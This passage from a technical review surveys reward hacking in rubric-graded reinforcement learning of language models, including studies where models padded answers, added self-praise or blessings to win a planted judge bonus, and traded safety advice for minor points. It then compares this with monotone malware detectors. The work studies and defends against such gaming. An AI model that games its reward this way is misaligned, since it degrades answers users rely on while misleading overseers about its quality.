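An answer that names the temperature and recommends aspirin scores 3/12. Adding the emergency advice raises the score to 8/12, and removing the aspirin raises it to 12/12. As with the complementary factors in the previous section, the reversal only adds a constant to every answer's total, so it has no effect on training under GRPO, the algorithm used in most of these experiments. GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation, which cancels any constant or scale factor shared by the whole group.

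A rubric's criteria have fixed wording, unlike BNRM's learned factors, and the judge stays the same throughout training. A language model can therefore raise its reward only by changing the judge's verdicts.

### Criteria credited by mistake

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how many of those changes a stronger judge would accept. They trained the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts or 19,806 science prompts. In each field, they did one run with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, keeping all other training settings the same.

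A panel of three models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) supplied the gold score and took no part in training. On the untrained model's answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92% in both fields.

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues listed the criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited at the previous check. Their exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

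| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's average reward rose from 0.25 before training to 0.38 at step 250, then fell to 0.36 at step 450, while the weak judge's reward kept rising. Scores on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, rose from 0.214 to 0.293 and then fell to 0.277, so the over-optimised model still scored higher than the untrained one. With the strong judge, the HealthBench score was 0.316 at the same final step.

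The exploitation rate probably rises in part because the model meets the easier criteria first, which leaves fewer genuine gains for later. The rate also counts a criterion as new each time the judge's verdict flips back to "met", so an inconsistent judge can keep it high after the model has stopped changing. But the falling panel and HealthBench scores do not depend on this measure. In medicine, the rate also rose by about 25 percentage points for models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, although the panel scored their answers higher overall.

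Among 53,447 cases where a judge wrongly gave credit, 36% involved answers that met only part of a criterion, such as one of two required items. In 35%, the judge inferred something the answer never stated, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of mistakes was almost the same for both.

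The panel can also be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts with those of medical and science experts, using an accuracy measure that gives passes and fails equal weight. The strong training judge scored 80, the panel members between 79 and 81, and the weak judge 75 to 76. Some of the 15–28% of credits that the panel rejected in the strong judge's runs may therefore have been correct. Requiring all three members to reject a credit reduces these errors but does not eliminate them.

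The warning sign that takes the least compute doesn't require the panel. They had the language model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers became without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the model learns to give such answers without seeing the rubric. The shrinkage closely tracked the panel's reward, with correlations of at least 0.91, and in every run the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's peak. The weak judge's reward did not show when to stop training.

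As with the unchecked citations in the first section, the monotone aggregator passes the extractor's mistakes directly into the reward, so the language model learns to cause more of them.

### A bias planted in the judge

Real judges have several biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a language model is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted a known one. Their testbed, CHERRL, computes

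reward = rubric score + α · b

where b is 1 if a second judge finds a chosen irrelevant feature in the answer and 0 otherwise. In the main experiments α is 0.5, so the reward is monotone in both the rubric score and the irrelevant feature. The four features were certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a fixed layout.

They trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two datasets, one for following instructions and one from HealthBench. In six of the eight runs, the model learned to collect the bonus while the original rubric score levelled off or fell. The exceptions were blessings in the instruction data and the fixed layout in HealthBench. They think the model produced these features too rarely to discover the bonus.

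Exploitation began between steps 68 and 478. Within each dataset, it began sooner when the feature was more common among good answers early in training. On HealthBench, blessings were about equally common in good and bad answers, and their exploitation began at step 68. The odds of self-praise were only 0.57 times as high in good answers as in bad ones, and its exploitation began at step 460. This negative association delayed exploitation but didn't prevent it, because the reward still gave self-praise a positive weight. A weight fitted to ratings of those early answers might have been zero, as with the backwards feature in the second section, but fitting would give less protection against blessings.

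The damage also differed between features. On IFBench, a test of instruction following, training without a bonus raised the score from 31.7 to 33.3, while training with one lowered it to between 23.7 and 27.3. On HealthBench, training without a bonus raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. The models trained with the other two bonuses scored 43.2 and 44.4, slightly better than the untrained model.

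Wang and colleagues know exactly what their models exploited, which is rare in this field. However, their bonus is large, equal to the rubric score above which they count an answer as successful. Smaller values of α also led to gaming in the runs they repeated, but a real judge's biases may be weaker and harder to separate from quality. Most of their evidence also comes from one small model.

### Qualities the rubric leaves out

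A better judge does not help with qualities that the rubric omits. To test this, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the final medical model from the strong-judge run with the untrained model on 500 prompts. The three panel models judged each pair of answers both with and without the rubric.

On 432 prompts, the panel's majority verdict favoured one model both with and without the rubric. The panel preferred the trained model on 373 of these prompts (86%) with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 355 (82%) without it. The average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what had changed.

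| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should contain, and only 9% was on errors or faults it should avoid. During training, the share of content criteria that answers satisfied rose from 28% to 43%, while the share of error-avoidance criteria they satisfied fell from 52% to 50%. Answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. This resembles the omitted-attribute theorem, in which optimisation drives down whatever the proxy does not measure.

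Longer answers also contained more false claims. But for a given prompt, the number of "contains" criteria an answer satisfied was almost uncorrelated with the proportion of its claims that were false. Much of the extra error may therefore come from answers making more claims rather than less accurate ones.

Even in the comparison without a rubric, the judges had instructions to rate conciseness and relevance, count false claims, and prefer a short, accurate answer to a longer one with several errors. A user who wanted thorough answers might have been less critical of the trained model. Each condition also had only one training run.

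A stronger judge reduced the loss in quality. By GPT-5.4's ratings, overall quality fell by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science after training with the weak judge, and by 0.95 and 0.31 with the strong judge. More than half of the loss therefore seems to depend on the judge, and the rest on what the rubric itself rewards.

### Trading one criterion for another

Even when a rubric includes the right criterion, a model can miss it and make up the points elsewhere. In the fever example, the emergency advice earns 5 points, but several minor facts could earn as many. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the damage to this kind of compensation.

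The experiments used Qwen3-4B, trained on medical rubrics with three runs per method. A separate AI judge then scored its answers to HealthBench questions for coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on each question's own detailed criteria, which resemble those in training. Appropriateness is the score on a smaller set of criteria agreed by physicians, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. After training on a weighted sum, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 and appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given only the words "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

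The incentive was visible before any training, when the researchers edited the model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a rubric item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key advice lowered it by 0.9 points, no more than a harmless paraphrase changed it.

Their remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups and awards a group's points only if the answer meets every criterion in it. If qᵢ is 1 for a criterion that is met and 0 otherwise, a group earns

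(total weight of the group) × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₘ

Grouping criteria keeps the reward monotone, and even entirely monotone in the sense of the third section, because meeting one criterion never reduces the value of meeting another. But it makes isolated facts worth less and completing a group worth more. Suppose four criteria are worth one point each and the model meets them independently. In a weighted sum, going from never to always meeting one of them adds 1 point to the expected reward. In a group, it adds 4 times the probability of meeting the other three, which is 0.5 points if the model meets each of them half the time and 2.9 points if it meets each 90% of the time.

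ProRubric also rewrites each group as one description and adds a clause that cancels the group's points for a failure such as delaying urgent care. The table separates these changes.

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with other weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, response limit halved | 27.1 | 30.4 |
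| Original criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| One overall score for the whole rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Grouping the original criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Neither changing the weights nor making the answers 42% shorter recovered any. A strong KL penalty restored appropriateness but also returned coverage to near its starting point. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that the penalty acts much like early stopping.

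The last row is evidence against attributing the improvement to the shape of the aggregator. In that setup, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single score, which didn't have to rise when the answer met another criterion. This worked as well as ProRubric. Partial credit within groups also worked about as well as all-or-nothing credit. The improvement seems to come from no longer awarding separate points for each small item, whether or not the replacement is monotone.

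None of these methods brought appropriateness back to the untrained model's level. ProRubric still sums scores across groups, so adding material still earns points. After training with it, the model's answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before. Some of the remaining shortfall in appropriateness may be due to the omission problem that Mahmoud and colleagues describe.

The effect varies by field. Training on a weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. In science, grouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric's rewritten groups recovered 7.5, so the wording given to the judge matters there too.

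AI judges may also disagree about which model is better. Two judges working without a rubric preferred the untrained medical model to the one trained on a weighted sum in 66% and 94% of pairs. For science, one judge preferred the untrained model in 1% of pairs and the other in 90%, so an experiment with only one of them would have reached a confident conclusion that depended on which judge was used.

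### Scoring a random part of the rubric

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the weighted sum but omits a random selection of criteria at each training step. It scores all answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their scores remain comparable. The reward at each step is still monotone, because omitting a criterion is the same as giving it a weight of zero.

On average, and ignoring normalisation, dropout leaves the trade-offs as they were and only adds noise. If each criterion has a probability f of being left out, the lead of one answer over another has

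mean = (1 − f) Σ wᵢdᵢ  and  variance = f(1 − f) Σ wᵢ²dᵢ²

where dᵢ is the difference between the two verdicts on criterion i. Suppose one answer leads by meeting a single criterion worth 4 points, and another leads by meeting four criteria worth 1 point each. With f = 0.5, both have an average lead of 2 points, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first and 1 for the second. Training therefore gets a less reliable signal for relying on a single criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition and do not claim to have established the mechanism.

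The experiments used Qwen3 models of three sizes, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 providing the gold score on separate benchmarks. Without dropout, the largest model's gold score in medicine peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score for the same answers rose to 72%. In science, the gold score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. The table gives average gold scores between steps 400 and 600.

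| Parameters | Medicine, no dropout | Medicine, 30% | Medicine, 50% | Science, no dropout | Science, 30% | Science, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. With half the criteria left out, the largest model's gold score in science still fell by 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. The peaks were similar, so a developer who could stop training at the peak would gain little from dropout. Leaving out about 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than leaving out none.

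Nearly every figure comes from a single run. Only the 4-billion-parameter model in medicine with 50% dropout was trained twice. Its two runs scored 26.2 and 23.1, and the second is no better than the run without dropout. The gains in medicine are small enough to be due to chance, while the larger gains in science are less likely to be.

Dropout also works poorly when several criteria reward the same behaviour. If two near-duplicates each have a 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only a quarter of the time, and otherwise the behaviour still earns points. Yang and colleagues therefore tried grouping criteria with similar wording and dropping them together. This raised the gold score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points in their main comparison. The 2.8-point gain came from the model they trained twice, and in the other pair of runs, grouping lowered the score by 1.1 points.

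They also tested POW3R, a method that gives more weight to criteria on which the sampled answers differ. Its average gold score in medicine was 27.0%, compared with 28.2% for the ordinary weighted sum. While a model is learning to game a criterion, its answers will differ on that criterion, so POW3R may reinforce the gaming by giving the criterion more weight.

### Estimating quality from the pattern of verdicts

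Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, treat the criteria like questions in an exam. Each has a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which measures how sharply it separates good answers from poor ones. An answer of quality z meets the criterion with probability

Φ(a(z − b))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The reward is the value of z that best explains all the verdicts, given a normal prior centred on zero. A small network predicts a and b from the prompt and the criterion's text.

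Suppose two criteria have discrimination 1 and difficulties 0 and 1, and the prior has variance 1. An answer that meets neither criterion gets a reward of −0.59. Meeting only the easier one gives 0.25, only the harder one 0.30, and both 1.04. A weighted sum with equal weights would give the same reward for meeting either criterion alone. Yazdani and colleagues prove that meeting an additional criterion always raises the reward when the criteria's parameters are fixed, so this aggregator is also monotone.

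Averaged over four datasets, Qwen3.5-4B met 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria when trained with the method than when trained on a weighted sum. On two other models, the differences were −0.2 and +0.1 points. Each condition had one run. The comparison uses rubric scores, so it provides little evidence about gaming. POW3R also beat the weighted sum here, by 0.9 points, although it lowered the gold score in Yang and colleagues' experiments.

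The method can give less weight to a criterion whose verdicts carry little information, which helps if a judge is unreliable on particular items. When Yazdani and colleagues corrupted the verdicts on only some of the criteria, their reward stayed closer to the uncorrupted one than a simple count of met criteria did. But the simple count did better when they made the judge more lenient towards longer answers. This leniency affects many criteria at once, and because the model assumes one underlying quality, it treats agreement between the criteria as evidence of a good answer. The model also cannot represent two qualities that trade off, or account for one that no criterion measures.

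### Limiting the influence of one criterion

Equally weighted criteria have unequal influence if the judge expresses its verdicts as degrees of confidence. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a criterion's gain as the difference between the judge's average score for answers that meet it and for answers that do not. If three equally weighted criteria have gains of 40, 10 and 10, an answer that meets only the first beats one that meets only the other two, by 40 to 20.

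Rescaling the scores so that every criterion has the same gain made the rankings less accurate when Fan and colleagues tried it with the true labels and Mistral-7B as the judge. The share of answer groups ranked in exactly the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another. Part of the reason is that dividing by a small gain magnifies that criterion's noise.

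Fan and colleagues propose clipping instead. For each group of answers, their method estimates a typical low score and a typical high score, then sets any score outside that range to the nearer limit. In the example, limiting each criterion's contribution to 15 would put the answer that meets two criteria ahead, by 20 to 15. Clipping is a non-decreasing function, so the aggregator remains monotone within the group. They report that clipping gave the best rankings among the methods they compared, and the best score on a writing benchmark when they used it for training.

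Clipping limits how much reward a language model can gain from one very confident mistake by the judge, but many moderately confident mistakes still add up. The method also defines the correct ranking of responses by the number of criteria they meet, so meeting one criterion can make up for failing another, which ProRubric is designed to prevent.

### When a criterion depends on another

Some criteria matter only if the answer meets others. Citing evidence deserves less credit when the facts are wrong, and a missing warning matters only if the answer gives advice that needs one. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, have a language model mark such dependencies for each rubric before training. Their method, GEAR, then discounts a criterion when the one it depends on is in doubt. With a single dependency, the adjusted verdict is

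q = p × [q₀ + (1 − q₀)λ]

where p is the judge's score for the criterion and q₀ is the adjusted score of the one it depends on. The factor λ is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 if the criterion does not apply at all without the other.

GEAR raised the average score on medical, writing and legal benchmarks from 66.4 to 72.6 for one language model and from 66.6 to 73.9 for another, over three runs each. Randomly rewiring the dependencies gave no benefit in medicine. Strict gating, which awards nothing for a criterion whose prerequisite fails, scored about 64 for both models, worse than the plain sum. Lv and colleagues think that gating discards valid credit when the judge misjudges the prerequisite. Strict conditions do not always hurt, since ProRubric's all-or-nothing groups did better than a sum in medicine.

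These gains were measured on rubric benchmarks, which may miss the same qualities as the training rubrics do. Human raters compared 250 pairs of answers and preferred GEAR's in 73% of the pairs that were not ties, but they assessed how well the answers fitted the rubric, not whether experts would find them correct. GEAR cannot add a criterion that the rubric omits, and it relies on the judge to recognise when a prerequisite fails.

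GEAR also breaks monotonicity in some rubrics. Suppose giving a specific dose earns 2 points, omitting the overdose warning loses 5, and the penalty applies only to answers that give a dose. An answer with neither a dose nor a warning scores 0. Adding the dose meets a desirable criterion but triggers the penalty, so the score falls to −3. A monotone aggregator of the original verdicts could not lower the score when the dose is added.

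A designer can restore monotonicity by writing the dependency into the criterion, for example by penalising a response that "gives a dose without a warning". The judge then has to check the combination, and a weighted sum with the penalty reversed is monotone again. When Lv and colleagues tested this kind of rewriting, the plain sum scored 66.5 averaged over both models, the rewritten criteria 70.2 and GEAR 73.3. Moving the dependency from the aggregator to the extractor therefore kept a little over half of GEAR's improvement over the plain sum.

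## Evidence from malware detection, where monotone scores face adversaries

A malware detector computes a suspicion score from a program's features, such as the library functions it uses, and flags the program if the score is above a threshold. Malware authors deliberately evade detection by adding content typical of harmless software until the score drops below the threshold. Removing the suspicious content is harder, because the malware may need it to work.

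A monotone score makes use of this asymmetry. If additions can only raise a program's feature values, and the score never falls when a value rises, then no addition can lower the score. Security researchers have tested this defence against attacks since 2018.

### Features that attackers can move in only one direction

Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, sorted the features of Windows programs by how easily an attacker could change them. They dropped features that attackers can easily switch both on and off, such as the network addresses a program contacts. They set the sign of each remaining feature so that the easy change raises the malware score. For example, an attacker can easily strip a trusted company's digital signature from a program but would struggle to obtain one for malware, so the feature equals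 1 when the signature is missing.

Incer and colleagues had to redefine some features. An attacker can load the same library in two ways, and switching between them turns one feature off and another on, so they merged the two features into one that the switch does not affect.

The data covered 1.1 million programs scanned between 2011 and 2014. At each of five dates, the detectors were trained on earlier scans and tested on the next 40,000. The monotone detector caught 61.9% of malware on average, with false alarms on 1.0% of benign programs. An ordinary detector caught 74.6%, with false alarms on 0.9%. The ordinary detector also used about twice as many features, so the constraint accounts for only part of the gap.

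Flagging a program when either detector flagged it recovered most of the loss. One such combination caught 73% of malware at a 1% false-alarm rate. The monotone detector alone caught 56%, and easy changes to those programs cannot hide them.

The guarantee is only as reliable as the judgement about which changes attackers can easily make. Microsoft reports that attackers have impersonated real businesses to obtain trusted signing certificates for malware. Incer and colleagues counted only well-known signers with no malware in their data, which reduces this risk. Microsoft's monotone detectors, in use since late 2018, do not use certificates. They run alongside ordinary detectors because they catch less malware overall, but one of them protects about 200,000 devices a month from malware that no other model catches.

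### The non-negative networks of 2018

Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, made neural networks monotone by forbidding negative weights. They trained two kinds of detector on 2 million Windows programs and simulated an attacker who knew every weight but could only add content.

The attack let 95.4% of malicious files evade MalConv, a network that reads a program's raw bytes. Constraining the network's weights to be non-negative reduced this to 0.6%. For a simpler detector based on short byte sequences, the constraint reduced evasion from 100% to zero. It also lowered accuracy in the absence of an attack, from 94.1% to 89.4% for MalConv and from 95.5% to 91.1% for the simpler detector, mostly because they missed more malware. The same constraint stopped attacks on two spam filters, but it lowered their accuracy from 96.5% to 82.6% and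 from 99.7% to 93.6%.

The remaining 0.6% came from the way MalConv represents files. It fills short files up to a fixed length with a special marker, and the network had learned to treat this marker as weak evidence of malware, probably because malware files tended to be smaller. Added content, even random bytes, displaced some of the markers and so lowered the score. This happened despite the non-negative weights because adding content reduced one of the features.

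Kouzemtchenko (2018), in *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions*, used 129,013 Android apps, of which 5,560 were malicious. Requiring non-negative weights reduced evasion from 96.7% to zero. The detector missed 6.29% of malware with or without this restriction, but false alarms rose from 0.21% to 0.75%. Penalising negative weights instead of forbidding them did worse on every measure.

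Kouzemtchenko also tested defensive distillation, which trains a network on another network's softened predictions. It appeared to cut evasion to as little as 3.4%. However, 95.3% of the apps altered to fool the undefended network also fooled a distilled one, so the defence had made attacks harder to find without removing the weakness. By contrast, a monotone detector's guarantee covers untested additions.

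### Robustness depends on the features

In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) call a detector robust if no change available to the attacker can turn a flagged program into an unflagged one. They prove that any detector is robust if those changes never lower its feature values and its aggregator is monotone.

They also argue the converse, that a monotone detector on suitable features can match any robust detector. Their proof builds these features from the original detector's scores and assumes that an attack never lowers those scores. But their definition of robustness only requires flagged programs to stay flagged. With a threshold of 0.5, an attack could lower a score from 0.9 to 0.8 and the detector would still be robust.

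Using the detector's verdict as the new feature (1 for malicious, 0 for benign) repairs the proof. If the detector is robust, no attack can lower this feature from 1 to 0, and a monotone aggregator only has to output it. The theorem is therefore little help in finding useful features, since the suitable feature may be the verdict itself. In the sixth section, a single non-negative factor reproduced an entire reward model in the same way.

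Gimenez and colleagues trained detectors on 12,000 malicious and 12,000 benign Windows programs, then ran eight automated attacks on 200 correctly detected malware samples. The table shows how often each detector withstood all eight attacks, together with its AUC, the probability that it scores a random malicious program higher than a random benign one.

| Features | Aggregator | AUC | Withstood all attacks |
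|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER, a standard set of several thousand | ordinary network | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| EMBER | monotone network | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| 40 chosen by hand | ordinary network | 89.9% | 100% |
| 40 chosen by hand | monotone network | 69.0% | 100% |
| Combinations learned from attacks | ordinary network | 94.3% | 91.0% |
| Combinations learned from attacks | monotone network | 93.0% | 96.0% |

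The monotone network was easier to evade than the ordinary one when both used the EMBER features. These include the proportion of each byte value in a file, which falls when other bytes are added, so the guarantee does not apply. When the networks used the 40 features chosen by hand, both withstood every attack tested. The constraint lowered AUC by 21 points in that case with no measured benefit, although only the monotone network is guaranteed to withstand untested attacks of the same kind.

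The methods in the last two rows use 1,033 examples of attacked programs to learn combinations of features that attacks do not lower. For instance, if an attacker replaces one function call with an equivalent one, the combined count of the two calls stays the same. The monotone version has a guarantee only if training covers every change the attacker can make and each change has the same effect on the features in every program.

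An ordinary random forest, which averages many decision trees, did better still when restricted to features that the recorded attacks never lowered. It withstood all eight attacks, with an AUC of 95.2%. In these tests, choosing the right features mattered more than making the aggregator monotone.

### Recovering the lost accuracy

A monotone detector loses accuracy because it cannot lower a program's suspicion score for harmless content. If a benign app has all the features of a malicious one, it must score at least as high. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) found in *More Is Never Less* that this affected 32% of malware when the detector used a fixed list of 10,000 features, but only 3% when it used every text string extracted from an app, such as the permissions the app requests.

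Their method, MalSets, therefore reads all the strings. A general-purpose text encoder turns each string into a list of numbers, and a small network converts that list into 200 non-negative values. For each of the 200 positions, MalSets keeps the highest value that any string in the app produces. It multiplies each of these maxima by a non-negative weight and adds the results to get the suspicion score. Adding a string to the app can raise a maximum but never lower it, so the score cannot fall. The small network needs no monotonicity constraint because it processes each string separately.

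An ordinary detector adds up the evidence for and against a file being malware. If one suspicious string contributes 3 points and each harmless string contributes −0.5, ten harmless strings bring the total down to −2. If the detector uses maxima instead of sums, the suspicious string keeps its full effect.

Herzog and colleagues trained their detectors on Google Play apps from 2021, updated them every month, and tested them on apps from July 2022 to December 2024. The full dataset contains 224,965 apps, about a tenth of them malicious. The F1 score in the table is the harmonic mean of the share of flagged apps that are malicious and the share of malicious apps that the detector flags.

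| Detector | F1 without attack | Evaded by the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 37.5 | 100% |
| Same network, non-negative weights | 13.1 | 0% |
| MalSets without the constraint | 48.1 | 96.5% |
| MalSets | 38.4 | 0% |

MalSets slightly outperforms the ordinary network, so it makes up for all of the 24-point drop that non-negative weights cause in that network. It still scores about 10 points, or 20%, lower than its own unconstrained version.

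The maximum and the text encoder each matter less than one might expect. Replacing the maximum with a sum gave an F1 score of 36.3, and replacing the encoder with a fixed list of strings gave 36.9. Part of the gain may come from the training settings, since MalSets' F1 score on the validation months fell from 76.9 to 65.8 when it was trained with the older network's settings.

None of the five attacks evaded MalSets, even though each could add up to 100 pieces of harmless code to an app and one used full knowledge of the detector. In another test, the attacker altered all malware and the detectors could train on the altered apps. The unconstrained version's F1 score then fell to 36.7 or 30.3, depending on the strength of the attack, while MalSets stayed at 38.4.

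The guarantee covers only additions, which can be of any size, so it does not protect against attackers who remove or disguise suspicious features or who plant misleading examples in the training data.

### Which sign a reward needs

Monotonicity helps here because the changes an attacker can easily make cannot move the score in the attacker's favour. The right sign for the constraint depends on whether the person gaming the score wants it higher or lower, and on which changes are easy to make.

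Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, give an example with the opposite sign for detecting malicious Twitter accounts. Fake accounts with more followers cost more, so suspicion should fall as followers increase. Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data*, study college applicants who can hide a bad test result. If the college accepts people who report only one high score, it must also accept those who report that score and a low one, or they will hide the low one. One of their methods uses positive feature values and positive weights, so withholding a result never helps. A rising score is right for applicants because they can easily withhold results.

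| Who or what games the score | Helpful change in score | Cheap move | Safe rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware author | lower suspicion | add harmless content | suspicion never falls with additions |
| Malicious Twitter account | lower suspicion | have few followers | suspicion never falls as followers decrease |
| College applicant | higher score | withhold a result | score never rises when a result is missing |
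| Language model in training | higher reward | add padding | reward never rises with padding |

The last row is an inference, since none of these papers applies the condition to reward models. If the inference is right, a reward that rises with features a language model can add freely has the wrong sign. The constraint then guarantees that padding never lowers the reward, whereas in malware detection it guarantees that padding never helps the malware author. The writer in the fifth section's effort example exploited a reward of this kind.

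*Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models* (2026) describes one such reward in use. The reward rises with length up to 50 words and also favours varied vocabulary and punctuation. It does not check the content, so any 50 different words with a full stop would earn the maximum.

A model can also learn during training to make additions that the designer never meant to reward. *CoRe* (2026) trained a language model to rewrite video-search queries. The model learned to append clauses naming several things the user might have meant, because the relevance score favoured text with more matching keywords. In *AffectGPT-R1* (2025), a model that names emotions began listing many of them, since each extra word was another chance of a match. The remedy was a factor that shrinks the reward when the list is longer than the reference list.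 For example, if the model predicts five labels and the reference has three, one version of the factor is 1/(5 − 3 + 1) = 1/3.

### What a reward that never rises with padding would cost

The matching guarantee for a reward model requires that the aggregator never give more reward for more padding, and that padding not raise any feature the aggregator rewards. The second requirement concerns the extractor, and the AI judges in the seventh section often failed it.

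The simplest measure of padding is length, but length is sometimes useful. If other features capture everything a longer answer adds, such as completeness, then not rewarding length itself does no harm. Otherwise the reward gives no credit for the benefits they miss. The second section's five answers, in order of increasing length, have true qualities of 1, 3, 4, 2 and 0. The closest curve that never rises is 2.67, 2.67, 2.67, 2, 0. It penalises padding beyond the third length, but a language model could cut an answer from the third length to the first and lose three points of true quality with no change in reward.

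Language models shorten their answers when the reward allows it. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) used a reward that penalised unsupported statements but not missing content, and answers shrank sharply within a few training steps. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), the reward depended only on whether the final label was correct, and explanations fell from about 250 words to fewer than 50.

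Length fails the condition that makes malware detection work, because a language model can delete text as easily as it adds it, while a malware author cannot freely delete the parts that do the damage. Under the rule that Incer and colleagues used, a designer would drop length from the reward.

A milder option is to limit the influence of length. Chen and colleagues define a stability property for features that attackers can change at will, under which changing one such feature, with the others fixed, can move the score by at most a constant c. If this were applied to length with c = 0.5, padding or cutting an answer could directly raise its score by at most half a point. Their Twitter detector satisfied five robustness properties at once, but its detection rate fell by 5.4% and its false alarm rate rose by 0.1%.

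A designer could also try to measure padding separately from useful content. *Measuring Semantic Progress in Multi-turn Dialogue via Information Gain* (2026) tested its proposed score by adding text to existing answers. Irrelevant and repeated text changed the score only slightly, while new and relevant text raised it substantially. The test is easier than training would be, because nobody optimised the added text to score well, and because the irrelevant text came from answers to unrelated prompts, chosen for their low similarity to the question.

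*From Refuse to Richness* reports better results from rubrics that list the content each answer should include. These rubrics reward additions, so they bring back the risk that the judge will give credit for padding.
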